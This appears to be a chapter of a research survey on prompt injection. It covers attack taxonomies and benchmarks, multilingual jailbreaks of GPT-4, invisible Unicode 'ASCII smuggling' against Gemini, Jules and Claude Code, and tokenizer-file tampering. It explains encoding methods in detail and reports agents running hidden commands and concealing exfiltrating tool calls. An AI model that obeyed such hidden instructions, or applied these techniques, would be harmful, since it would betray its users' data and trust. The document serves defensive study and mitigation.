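One winner's account shows how a defence can push attackers towards particular mechanisms. Tsun-Han Chiang, who came fourth, told MSRC that he first imitated the special tokens that mark roles in a conversation. The judge model tended to detect these, so he switched to HTML, which contains similar symbols. He also tried other languages and random characters. These techniques change an instruction's apparent source or its legibility, the two mechanisms with the largest gaps in the table.

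One benchmark, Agent Security Bench, skews the benchmark averages. It contributes 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names, and none of these templates changes legibility or gives a reason to comply. Without them, the share of benchmark templates that change legibility rises to about 9%, and the share that give a reason to comply rises to about 52%. The gap in legibility is still very large, but the gap in reasons to comply mostly disappears. The LLMail-Inject sample is also biased because it over-represents submissions that got the assistant to call its email function. It shows what contestants tried, but not which mechanisms worked best.

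Contestants in LLMail-Inject combined more mechanisms per attack than the benchmark templates do. About 77% of the templates use one or two mechanisms, and Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attacks usually combine only a few. About 77% of the LLMail-Inject attacks use three or more. The conclusion fits the benchmarks and the thirteen incidents, but not these attacks, which were written against a live defence.

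These findings limit what a good benchmark score can mean. AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn, which are often used to evaluate defences for agents, each cover only two to four mechanisms, and none has a template that changes the situation. Only two of the thirteen benchmarks cover all six mechanisms with genuine injections, and those two have 174 templates between them. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks report which mechanisms they cover, include attacks that people adapted to a defence, and add extra examples for legibility, situation and response form. The contest strongly supports adding legibility examples, but the case for situation examples rests on completeness, because contestants changed the situation less often than the benchmarks do.

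### Sorting attacks by how the attacker found them

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how the text is produced, a distinction PIAtlas omits by design. It reviews 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. In 23, the attacks came from heuristics, mostly hand-written templates. In the other 14, a program searched for effective text, either by using the model's internal calculations or by trying variants and keeping the best.

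The two schemes can group the same attacks differently. Wang and colleagues class both a fake system heading and an invented emergency as manual templates, while PIAtlas separates them. PIAtlas gives identical labels to a sentence that a person typed and the same sentence found by a program after thousands of attempts. PIAtlas is more informative for a tester who wants to know which kinds of text a model has faced. But the effort behind an attack also matters, as the adaptive searches by Nasr and colleagues showed. A benchmark with fixed texts could cover all six mechanisms and still not measure the effect of that effort.

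Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers in their survey used automated search to find attacks, but researchers tested defences mainly against handwritten templates. The survey's search for papers ended in October 2025, so it misses the most recent work.

Damianakis and Psounis want to combine the two approaches in a program that picks a mechanism and then searches for wording that uses it. They say that in preliminary tests on models including GPT-6 Sol, their program broke a high share of AgentDojo's tasks at least once. They haven't published the figures or compared the program with a search that doesn't use PIAtlas, so whether the classification helps find attacks is still unproven.

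The survey also raises a problem for any scheme based on the injected text. An agent often has to act on what it reads, for instance when a user tells it to follow a project's configuration file. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks. An instruction in the data may then be legitimate and worded no differently from an attacker's. They built a benchmark with five kinds of these tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many of the defences had done well on older benchmarks by suppressing the material the agent read, but the agent needs that material for these tasks.

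Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* is a practitioner scheme, presented as a map for auditors and penetration testers. Its 172 entries are sorted by what the attacker wants, how the attacker manipulates the model, how the text gets past filters and where it enters the system. It mixes the categories that PIAtlas keeps apart, but someone planning to test a whole product needs to consider entry points and goals anyway.

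### Could there be a seventh mechanism?

Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a heuristic and their coverage a hypothesis that evidence could refute. Their main support comes from comparing the classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications of injections and jailbreaks. They placed 779 of these categories in at least one of the six classes. The other 709 concerned something else, such as goals or delivery, and none required a seventh class.

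That support is weaker than it sounds, because Damianakis and Psounis made the placements themselves and could set aside any category that fitted none of the six by treating it as a matter of delivery, goal or search. The labelled records could not have included a counterexample either, because anything left over counts as a manipulation of the instruction.

Researchers could run a better test by holding the request and the delivery fixed, changing a feature of the text that none of the six classes covers, and measuring whether the model complies more often. If it did, there would be a seventh mechanism. Under their rules for revision, Damianakis and Psounis would add a class only if it also appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents and had its own kind of defence. These conditions keep the list tidy, but they mean that a new kind of attack would have no class when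 defenders first encountered it.

The number of classes could also shrink. Damianakis and Psounis would merge two of them if models handle both parts of the text in one decision, and the work of Ye and colleagues on role labels gives some reason to expect this. PIAtlas treats a stranger's imitation of the user in ordinary prose as a reason to comply. But Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role labels in a model's internal activity, which suggests that the imitation may work by changing who the text appears to come from. If so, the boundary between prose and tags reflects how people classify attacks more than how models process them.

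Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether the classes could be found in the text without using the labels. They used a language model to convert each benchmark template into a point in space and then grouped nearby points. When they instructed the model to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic, the groups matched the PIAtlas labels with a score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Sorting the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. In a version with ten groups, only 0.3% of pairs that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks ended up in the same group, compared with 15% of random pairs. The groups largely reflect each benchmark's style of writing. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the conversion into points, which may be right, but the result doesn't yet show that the six classes exist independently of the labels.

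The corpus also excludes datasets that contain only jailbreaks, because they don't meet the definition of prompt injection. The comparison with earlier classifications did include jailbreak schemes, but leaving out the datasets affects the frequencies. Personas, fictional settings and bans on refusing are standard jailbreak techniques, and they belong to the two mechanisms that look rare in LLMail-Inject and fairly rare in the benchmarks. The 24 templates from Agent-SafetyBench show how much the choice of data matters, since 20 of them are really jailbreaks. Of the 24, 67% change the situation and 71% constrain the form of the response, but the four genuine injections do neither.

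## Evasion by language and by invisible characters: multilingual safety tests and the Gemini dispute

In an attack on legibility, an attacker can hide an instruction from the people and filters around a language model while keeping it readable to the model. The model can read dozens of languages and receives every character in a message, while its user reads a few languages and sees only what the screen displays. A guard classifier may also understand less than the model it protects. These attacks were far more common in the LLMail-Inject contest than in benchmarks.

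Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, distinguish the *visibility* of such an instruction from its *interpretability*. An instruction is visible if it appears in the view a reviewer inspects, and interpretable if the reviewer could understand it, once exposed, without translating or decoding it.

| | Reviewer understands it once exposed | Reviewer has to translate or decode it |
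|---|---|---|
| Appears on screen | An ordinary sentence on a web page | A sentence in an unfamiliar language, or in Base64 |
| Doesn't appear on screen | An ordinary sentence in an HTML comment | Invisible characters that stand for binary digits |

Both properties depend on the reviewer. Ana can check her Spanish email about lunch only if she reads Spanish. Defences also have to match the property. Revealing hidden characters doesn't help a reviewer who can't read Zulu if the characters spell out a Zulu sentence, and a translation tool is no use for text that nobody knows is there. Sometimes the assistant misses text that a person can see. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) describes a demonstration in which custom fonts show a person instructions that the assistant never receives.

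Base64, for example, turns "Hi" into "SGk=", which looks like nonsense to a reader but is a greeting to a model that can decode it. According to AWS's guide *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, attackers encode forbidden words in the request, or they ask for an encoded answer so that an output filter won't recognise it. Chang and colleagues point out that a filter may reject encoded text just because it looks odd. A filter can't reasonably reject text just because it is in a language that millions of people speak.

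### Why some languages have weaker protection

During pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection that includes many languages. Safety training comes later, and for the early chatbots at least, it focused mainly on English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that this sequence makes multilingual jailbreaks possible, because safety training doesn't properly regulate the abilities the model has already gained in other languages.

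Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages to some extent, so a language without safety examples isn't necessarily unprotected. The risk is greatest where a model can write a useful answer in a language but its refusals haven't carried over. A model that couldn't read Zulu would be safe from requests in Zulu, so getting better at a language can make a model less safe in it unless its safety training improves too.

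Filters can have the same weakness. Chang and colleagues note that a detector such as DeBERTa, a small text-classification model, may not understand every language that the agent does. The translated training samples for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers should narrow this gap for the languages they cover.

### GPT-4 in Zulu and Scots Gaelic

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) of Brown University measured how translating harmful requests affects GPT-4's refusals. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public benchmark, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 without any role-play or other jailbreak technique, and translated the answers back into English. Human annotators then decided whether each answer engaged with the request, refused it or was unclear.

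The researchers sorted the languages by how much data is available in them. Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani were the four "low-resource" languages.

| Form of the request | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| English in Base64 | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
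| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's headline figure is higher than any in the table. For 79% of the instructions, at least one of the four low-resource languages worked. That is the success rate of an attacker who tries all four, which is cheap to do, since Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been

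$$1 - (1 - 0.531)(1 - 0.431)(1 - 0.289)(1 - 0.160) \approx 0.84$$

The real figure is only slightly lower, so an instruction that GPT-4 refused in Zulu still had a good chance of working in another language. By the same measure, the four high-resource languages, including Hindi, worked for 11% of the instructions. AIM, the most popular prompt on a jailbreak-sharing website at the time, worked for 56%.

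Base64 had been one of the more successful jailbreaks in earlier research, but it almost never worked here. Yong and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 already had safeguards against it. Developers can block Base64 because few people need to chat in it, but blocking Zulu would also shut out the people who speak it.

The percentages count answers that engaged with the request, whether or not they were useful. Many of the answers were coherent and harmful but less detailed than those AIM produced. When asked for a hacking script, GPT-4 sometimes took "script" to mean the text of a play. When requests were in Hmong or Guarani, it often just identified the language or translated the request. Yong and colleagues didn't investigate whether poor translation or GPT-4's weak grasp of the languages caused the unclear answers. They also couldn't establish why the attack worked, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed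 how GPT-4 learned these languages.

These rates show how misleading a test in a single language can be, since testing GPT-4 only in English would have given a success rate of about 1%. They don't describe current models, because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

### The joint test in ten languages

Public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK have since run a joint exercise, led by Singapore, on how to conduct multilingual tests properly. They tested in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

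The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced over 6,000 new translations, some by machine, and had native speakers check them. They ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which appear in the results only as Model A and Model B. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Human annotators reviewed these judgements and made the final decisions.

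On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Protection was generally a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result, a much smaller gap than Yong and colleagues found. The two tests aren't really comparable, however, because the joint exercise mixed harmful prompts with innocent ones and included none of the four low-resource languages from their study.

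The models did not always do best in English. On privacy, Model A's English answers were acceptable about 8% less often than its answers in the best other language, and Model B's about 14% less often. Results also depended heavily on the model, and in Kiswahili the two differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category.

Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one of the models. But the 251 prompts in this category come from a dataset of prompt injections, which includes attempts to override earlier instructions or extract a password. The testers also put the system instructions and the attack into one message, so the models had no role labels to show which part had authority. The low scores therefore reflect both failures of safety training and failures to rank instructions by authority,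 which was harder here than in a normal application.

Some of the unacceptable answers were incoherent rather than dangerous. One model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. It replied with a jumble about the film industry, then switched to English and discussed where Reese Witherspoon was born. Answers like this were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during the exercise because a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" didn't suit such cases.

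The model used as a judge also made mistakes. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of training text, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Most often, the judge accepted a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. For example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The judge, unlike the human annotator, accepted an answer that mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

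These errors also matter for defence, because a guard classifier does much the same job as the judge. A model that can't identify harmful answers in Japanese will make a poor filter for Japanese.

Translation also causes problems. The Canadian team translated its prompts for readers in Hong Kong but assessed the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the requests were no longer harmful under Canadian law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same output can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. They call their results only indicative because most languages had one test run and only a few annotators.

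Later studies have tried to improve how answers are judged. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged answers more accurately in the original language than in English translation. Native speakers also labelled a sample of the answers. Their agreement was 0.86 in English but only 0.70 in Bengali, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so some of the difficulty affects human judges too. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, scores answers on a five-point scale, which lets the judge record when an answer warns first and then helps.

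The institutes' next joint exercise was about agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). An agent that misunderstands a sentence in Telugu may act on the mistake, which is more serious than giving a garbled answer in a chat window.

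### A notification in two languages

Attackers can also hide an instruction from the user by writing it in a language the user doesn't read. The security company SafeBreach showed how to do this to Google's assistant Gemini with phone notifications. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞*, gives the example of a Chinese speaker on holiday in Thailand who doesn't read Thai. The attacker sends a message that asks in Chinese whether to turn on a lamp, then tells Gemini in Thai to disregard the Chinese and turn off the lights in the room. The user takes the Thai for garbled text and says yes, and Gemini treats this as consent to the Thai instruction.

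In a second version, the attacker puts the real question inside a link. Gemini doesn't read links aloud, so a person using it by voice agrees to something they never heard. Chang and colleagues define visibility relative to a particular view because text that is visible on a screen may be left out of speech.

Safety training does little to stop this attack because turning off a light is a harmless request. The attack also gets around the confirmation step, which only protects people who can tell what they are confirming. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google mitigated it in mid-November by improving its content classifiers. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the same research for English readers in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*.

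### How tag characters hide text

Every ordinary English letter has an ASCII code, usually written in hexadecimal, a number system with sixteen digits instead of ten. "H" is 48 and "i" is 69. Unicode also contains a set of *tag characters*, which are in effect an invisible copy of ASCII. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to a letter's code gives its tag character:

$$48 + \text{E0000} = \text{E0048} \qquad 69 + \text{E0000} = \text{E0069}$$

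The invisible version of "Hi" is therefore U+E0048 U+E0069. On most screens these two characters show nothing and take up no space, but copying and pasting the surrounding text copies them too. Subtracting E0000 from each code point recovers the word.

Unicode introduced tag characters to mark which language a text is in, then abandoned that use. They now form part of a few flag emoji. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows that the flag of England consists of a black flag followed by the tag characters for "gbeng" and one that marks the end. Tag characters are invisible by design, since software that doesn't recognise them is supposed to display nothing.

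Many tokenizers keep tag characters as tokens of their own. Some models can then read them as the corresponding letters, but others can't, according to *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for the testing tool garak. Riley Goodside, a security researcher, made the problem public on 11 January 2024, according to Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection*. He hid an instruction in innocent-looking text, and when he pasted it into ChatGPT, the chatbot produced an image. Johann Rehberger then built a tool for writing and decoding such text, which he presented in *ASCII Smuggler Tool* on his blog, Embrace The Red. The technique is now widely known as *ASCII smuggling*.

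Hiding text in tag characters has at least one harmless use. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers add these characters to an assignment. The assignment looks the same to students, but a chatbot given a pasted copy also receives the hidden text, which can leave a recognisable trace in its answer.

### How often models follow invisible instructions

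*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested this with 30 visible trivia questions, each paired with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave the hidden answer and not the correct one.

Graves hid the text in two ways. One used tag characters. The other used one invisible character for 0 and another for 1, with eight characters per letter, so "Hi" would take sixteen. He also varied the system prompt, which contained either no hint, a statement that certain characters hid an instruction, or complete decoding rules. In half the tests, the model could run Python code. The table averages the results over both encodings and all levels of hint.

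| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |

Running code helps because a short program can do the subtraction exactly. The results also depended heavily on hints, which the averages don't show. Without hints or code, no model followed the hidden text more than 1.1% of the time. With code alone, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. With both hints and code, Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters every time, while GPT-5.2 almost never followed them but followed the binary version about 70% of the time.

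A stranger who emails Ana controls only the email, so the low rates without hints are the relevant ones for her. The high rates apply to an attacker who can also influence the system prompt, for instance by supplying a tool description. Graves tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models, and results for Gemini look quite different.

### FireTail's report on Gemini

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, tried ASCII smuggling on six assistants. In one test, described in Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, he sent Gemini a visible request for five random words, followed by an invisible instruction to print "FireTail". Gemini followed the invisible instruction, although he had given no hint that anything was hidden. Grok and DeepSeek were also vulnerable. ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the invisible characters before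 they reached the model.

Markopoulos then tested Google Calendar, which Gemini can read for its users, by sending an invitation with the visible title "Meeting" and the hidden continuation "It is optional." The calendar showed the victim only the first word, but Gemini reported both. Hidden text could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser. In the test he published as vict0ni, the hidden text named Barack Obama as the organiser. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation, because Gemini read it as soon as it arrived in the calendar.

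FireTail also described a shop that uses a model to summarise customer reviews. One review praises a phone's battery, followed by invisible text recommending a fraudulent website, and the website then appears in the summary. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Markopoulos showed Google that an invisible instruction could get Gemini to recommend a malicious site selling discounted phones.

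The email scenario would be more serious. A user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information or send out contact details. Android Authority says an attacker could do this, but FireTail reportedly demonstrated only that Gemini could be made to give users false information.

### Google's reply and the case for each side

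FireTail reported its findings on 18 September, and Google declined to act. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks."

Google's position has some merit. Anyone can already send an invitation that names a false organiser in visible text, and the victim still has to believe it and click the link. Removing tag characters would also leave attackers with many other ways to hide text. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes the hidden prompt as white text on a white background in a font of size zero. A filter for tag characters would let that text through because it consists of ordinary letters. FireTail also sells software that detects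 ASCII smuggling, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

But users can't protect themselves by looking carefully at what they receive, as they would against social engineering, because the characters are invisible. The assistant's account differs from what the calendar shows, and the user may well trust the assistant. It is also hard to see why Google should leave this to its users when three competing products seemed to remove the characters without much trouble. The AWS guide on character smuggling calls such protection "fundamental" for critical applications.

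The word "only" is the weakest part of Google's reply, because a month earlier Rehberger had shown that hidden text could make one of Google's own products run code. In Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, he put invisible instructions into a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem, and asked Google's coding agent Jules to look at it. Jules wrote a plan, which was approved automatically, then added a function that the visible text didn't mention and compiled and ran the program. The attack worked once the user gave the agent an issue written by a stranger, without anyone having to believe a false statement.

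Google had also taken a different view earlier, accepting the issue as a valid bug when Rehberger first reported in February 2024 that its models followed hidden instructions. The models weren't very good at reading tag characters then. He found that they improved a lot with Gemini 2.5 in 2025, although they still didn't follow hidden text every time.

Google's description fits the spoofed calendar entry reasonably well, but not the underlying weakness. The same invisible sentence misleads a user when Gemini can only report it, and does direct damage when the model can run commands. The attack is possible because the model reads the invisible text, but its severity depends on the application.

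### Whether Google has changed course

Google has fixed some closely related attacks. In November 2025, it made a change to stop SafeBreach's two-language notifications. Another attack it fixed also used calendar invitations, but with the instruction in ordinary visible language. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo put the instruction in an invitation's description, where it did nothing until the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) confirms that Google added protections after Miggo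 reported the attack.

In both cases Gemini did something the user hadn't asked for, while in FireTail's it passed on false information. Google may have that distinction in mind, but it doesn't explain the response to Rehberger's findings. In late 2025 he tested Antigravity, a new Google programming tool, and hidden text in a source file got it to run a command. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* that Gemini 3 was "exceptional" at interpreting invisible instructions. Google published a list of Antigravity's known problems and said it was working on fixes, but Rehberger found that it still hadn't dealt with tag characters in the model or in the interface that other developers use. In February 2026 he still listed Gemini among the models known to follow instructions hidden in those characters.

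Google could also change this without announcing it. Kevin Townsend of SecurityWeek reported that an attack called cryptographic context injection had gradually become less successful against Gemini. The researchers behind the attack couldn't tell whether Google had updated a filter, the model or both.

Results for Anthropic's products varied with the route into the model. FireTail found that Claude seemed to remove tag characters, but Claude Opus 4 followed them when Graves reached the model directly and supplied hints. In early 2026 Rehberger hid instructions in a *skill*, a file that teaches an agent how to do a task. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded the file and ran the hidden command, with automatic approval of commands switched on. When Rehberger tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters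 and refused. Anthropic's chat website had no such protection for skills when he checked it at about the same time. Someone who tested only one of these products could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

### Smuggling text in an emoji

Unicode has other invisible characters besides tag characters. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes 256 *variation selectors*, which adjust the appearance of the character before them, for example by choosing between two versions of a symbol. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte, and a string of them can represent any data.

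FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* describes tests that attached such strings to emoji. Decoding them is less direct than decoding tag characters. For example, "H" becomes U+E0138, whose last two hexadecimal digits, 38, equal 56 in decimal. Adding 16 gives 72, the ASCII code for "H". When Gemini received a smiley with a hidden "hello", it detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode them. It followed a hidden command only after the researchers explained the decoding rule in the visible text.

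| Assistant | Tag characters | Emoji smuggling with a decoding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Worked | Worked |
| Grok | Worked | Worked on the second attempt |
| DeepSeek | Worked | Failed |
| ChatGPT | Failed | Failed |
| Claude | Failed | Failed |
| Copilot | Failed | No result given |
| Meta's assistant | No result given | Failed |

Emoji smuggling is less useful against someone like Ana because the attacker has to supply the rule, and she might wonder why an email explains how to convert hexadecimal numbers. It is better suited to getting a message past a log or a filter. FireTail points out that a security team reading the log afterwards might see only a smiley.

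### Filtering and its cost

The obvious defence is to delete tag characters, which have codes from E0000 to E007F, before the text reaches the model. The AWS guide shows how a simple filter can fail in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If an attacker writes two first halves followed by two second halves, the middle two make a complete tag character, which the filter deletes. The outer two are then next to each other and make a new one. AWS solves this by repeating the deletion until nothing changes and removing any stray halves.

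A minor drawback of removing tag characters is that the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags. AWS considers this acceptable for most businesses. Blocking the whole message would be more disruptive, since the assistant could then reject an innocent message for containing one of these flags.

A more careful filter can tell most flag emoji from hidden sentences by counting consecutive tag characters. The flag of England uses six, and Rehberger's scanner raises a serious alert for more than ten in a row or more than 100 anywhere in a file. The limit of ten lets very short messages through, such as "Hi". Rehberger ran the scanner on two public collections of skills and found emoji and a few test files for security scanners, but no hidden instructions.

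Developers also have to decide where to put the filter. Rehberger wants Google to deal with the problem in the model or its interface, because otherwise every application built on Gemini inherits it. Graves thinks filtering in the tokenizer would be most robust, since the model would then never receive the hidden text. AWS instead gives application developers code to run themselves, which protects only applications whose developers know about the problem.

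Removing tag characters doesn't stop the other methods. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, Rehberger showed that any text can be encoded with just two invisible characters, much like the binary version in Graves's tests. Deleting all zero-width characters would break many emoji, which need an invisible joiner to combine their parts. Graves warns that Indic scripts such as Telugu also use these joiners in normal writing, so deleting them would damage ordinary text in languages that safety training already covers less well. Graves recommends looking for the patterns that encodings produce instead.

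## Tokenizer attacks: NVIDIA's altered vocabulary file and forged control tokens

Filtering invisible characters in the tokenizer, as Graves suggests, works only if the tokenizer is sound. Someone who can edit its vocabulary file can change what the model receives without changing the text on the screen. Attackers without access to the file can still exploit how the tokenizer converts their text into numbers.

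### From text to numbers

Most language models use a tokenizer built by *byte-pair encoding*. A program starts with a vocabulary of single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds that pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough, usually at tens of thousands of entries. Suppose the collection is mostly about cats and the program stops after two merges:

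| Number | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | c |
| 2 | a |
| 3 | t |
| 4 | s |
| 5 | at |
| 6 | cat |
| 7 | reserved marker that opens the user's turn |

To encode "cats", the tokenizer starts with four single letters and applies the merges in the order the program learned them. It joins "a" and "t", then joins "c" and "at". No other merge applies, so the model receives "cat" and "s" as the numbers 6 and 4. To decode, the tokenizer looks up the piece for each number and joins the pieces. The software looks for reserved markers first and applies the merges only to the text between them.

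Everything the model learned about cats in training is attached to the number 6, and stays attached even if someone later edits the table.

### Turning "deny" into "allow"

In 2024, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, showed how such an edit could reverse an instruction. The example in *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model, and the sentence "deny all unauthorized users".

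| | Start | deny | all | unauthorized | users | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 101 | 9772 | 2035 | 24641 | 5198 | 102 |
| Altered file | 101 | 3499 | 2035 | 24641 | 5198 | 102 |

In the original file, 3499 is the number for "allow". If an attacker changes one entry so that "deny" also gets this number, the prompt "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as the numbers for "allow all unauthorized users". NVIDIA calls this an *encoding attack*. A *decoding attack* uses the same access to change the output. The model correctly answers with 9772, the original number for "deny", but the tokenizer prints "allow".

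Giving two words the same number can leave a visible trace, because the tokenizer may turn 3499 back into either word. An attacker can avoid this by swapping the two words' numbers. The user's "deny" then reaches the model as "allow", but if the model repeats the instruction, the tokenizer turns "allow" back into "deny".

NVIDIA shows that the edit changes the token IDs but doesn't measure how a model behaves afterwards, though a model that receives only token IDs can't detect the edit. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) had already proposed a similar attack, which replaces a model's tokenizer so that the model misreads chosen trigger words, without retraining.

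Decoding attacks are more dangerous in agents, where software may act on the model's output before a person reads it. Working for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated three such attacks in *Tokenizer Tampering*, each by changing the text of a single token. One edit sent every web address the model wrote through a server the attacker controlled. Another turned a harmless command for listing files into one that deleted a file. The third paired every legitimate tool call with another that sent out secret keys stored on the machine. The attacker's server then replied with a prompt injection telling the model not to mention the extra call.

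In all three cases the model chose sensible tokens, so better safety training wouldn't have prevented the damage.

### How an attacker reaches the file

The attacker needs write access to the file, or to something that decides which file the software loads. NVIDIA's examples include the online repository that supplies the model and the local folder where the software keeps its copy. An attacker could also alter the file while a company packages its application, or place a script in the startup folder of Jupyter, a popular programming tool. Someone with that access could often do other damage too, but the tokenizer is attractive because it is a readable text file, far easier to edit for a specific effect than a model's weights, and because security checks tend not to cover it. Fine-tuning a model doesn't rebuild its vocabulary, so Divyanshu warns that a tampered file will carry over to any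 derived model.

An attacker can also publish a malicious model and wait for people to download it, without breaking into anything. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attackers hid a Windows trojan at the end of the model file, then altered the message template so that the model would print a command for unpacking it. They didn't alter the vocabulary, but a poisoned vocabulary could spread the same way. A download doesn't mean that anyone ran the command, so "victims" in the title is probably too strong.

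### Detecting an altered file

NVIDIA recommends tracking tokenizer versions, checking the file's integrity at runtime, and logging tokens as well as text. A text log would show only that the user asked to "deny all unauthorized users", which looks fine. Logging tokens would also record the token number 3499, but an investigator would need a clean copy of the vocabulary to see what was wrong.

An integrity check compares the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the hash of the original. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for a whole model. The publisher lists the hashes of the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, then signs the list cryptographically. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed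 all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

The software should run the check when it loads the file, since an attacker may have edited the file after the download. A signature proves only that the file is the one the publisher signed, so it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

A simpler check, that every token has its own text and every text its own token, would raise alarms about clean files. NVIDIA says this should be true of any tokenizer, but *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) reports 8,381 pairs of tokens with the same text in Google's Gemma 2 and 309,862 in Meta's Llama 3. The check would also miss an attacker who swapped "deny" and "allow", because a swap creates no duplicates.

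### Forging a change of speaker

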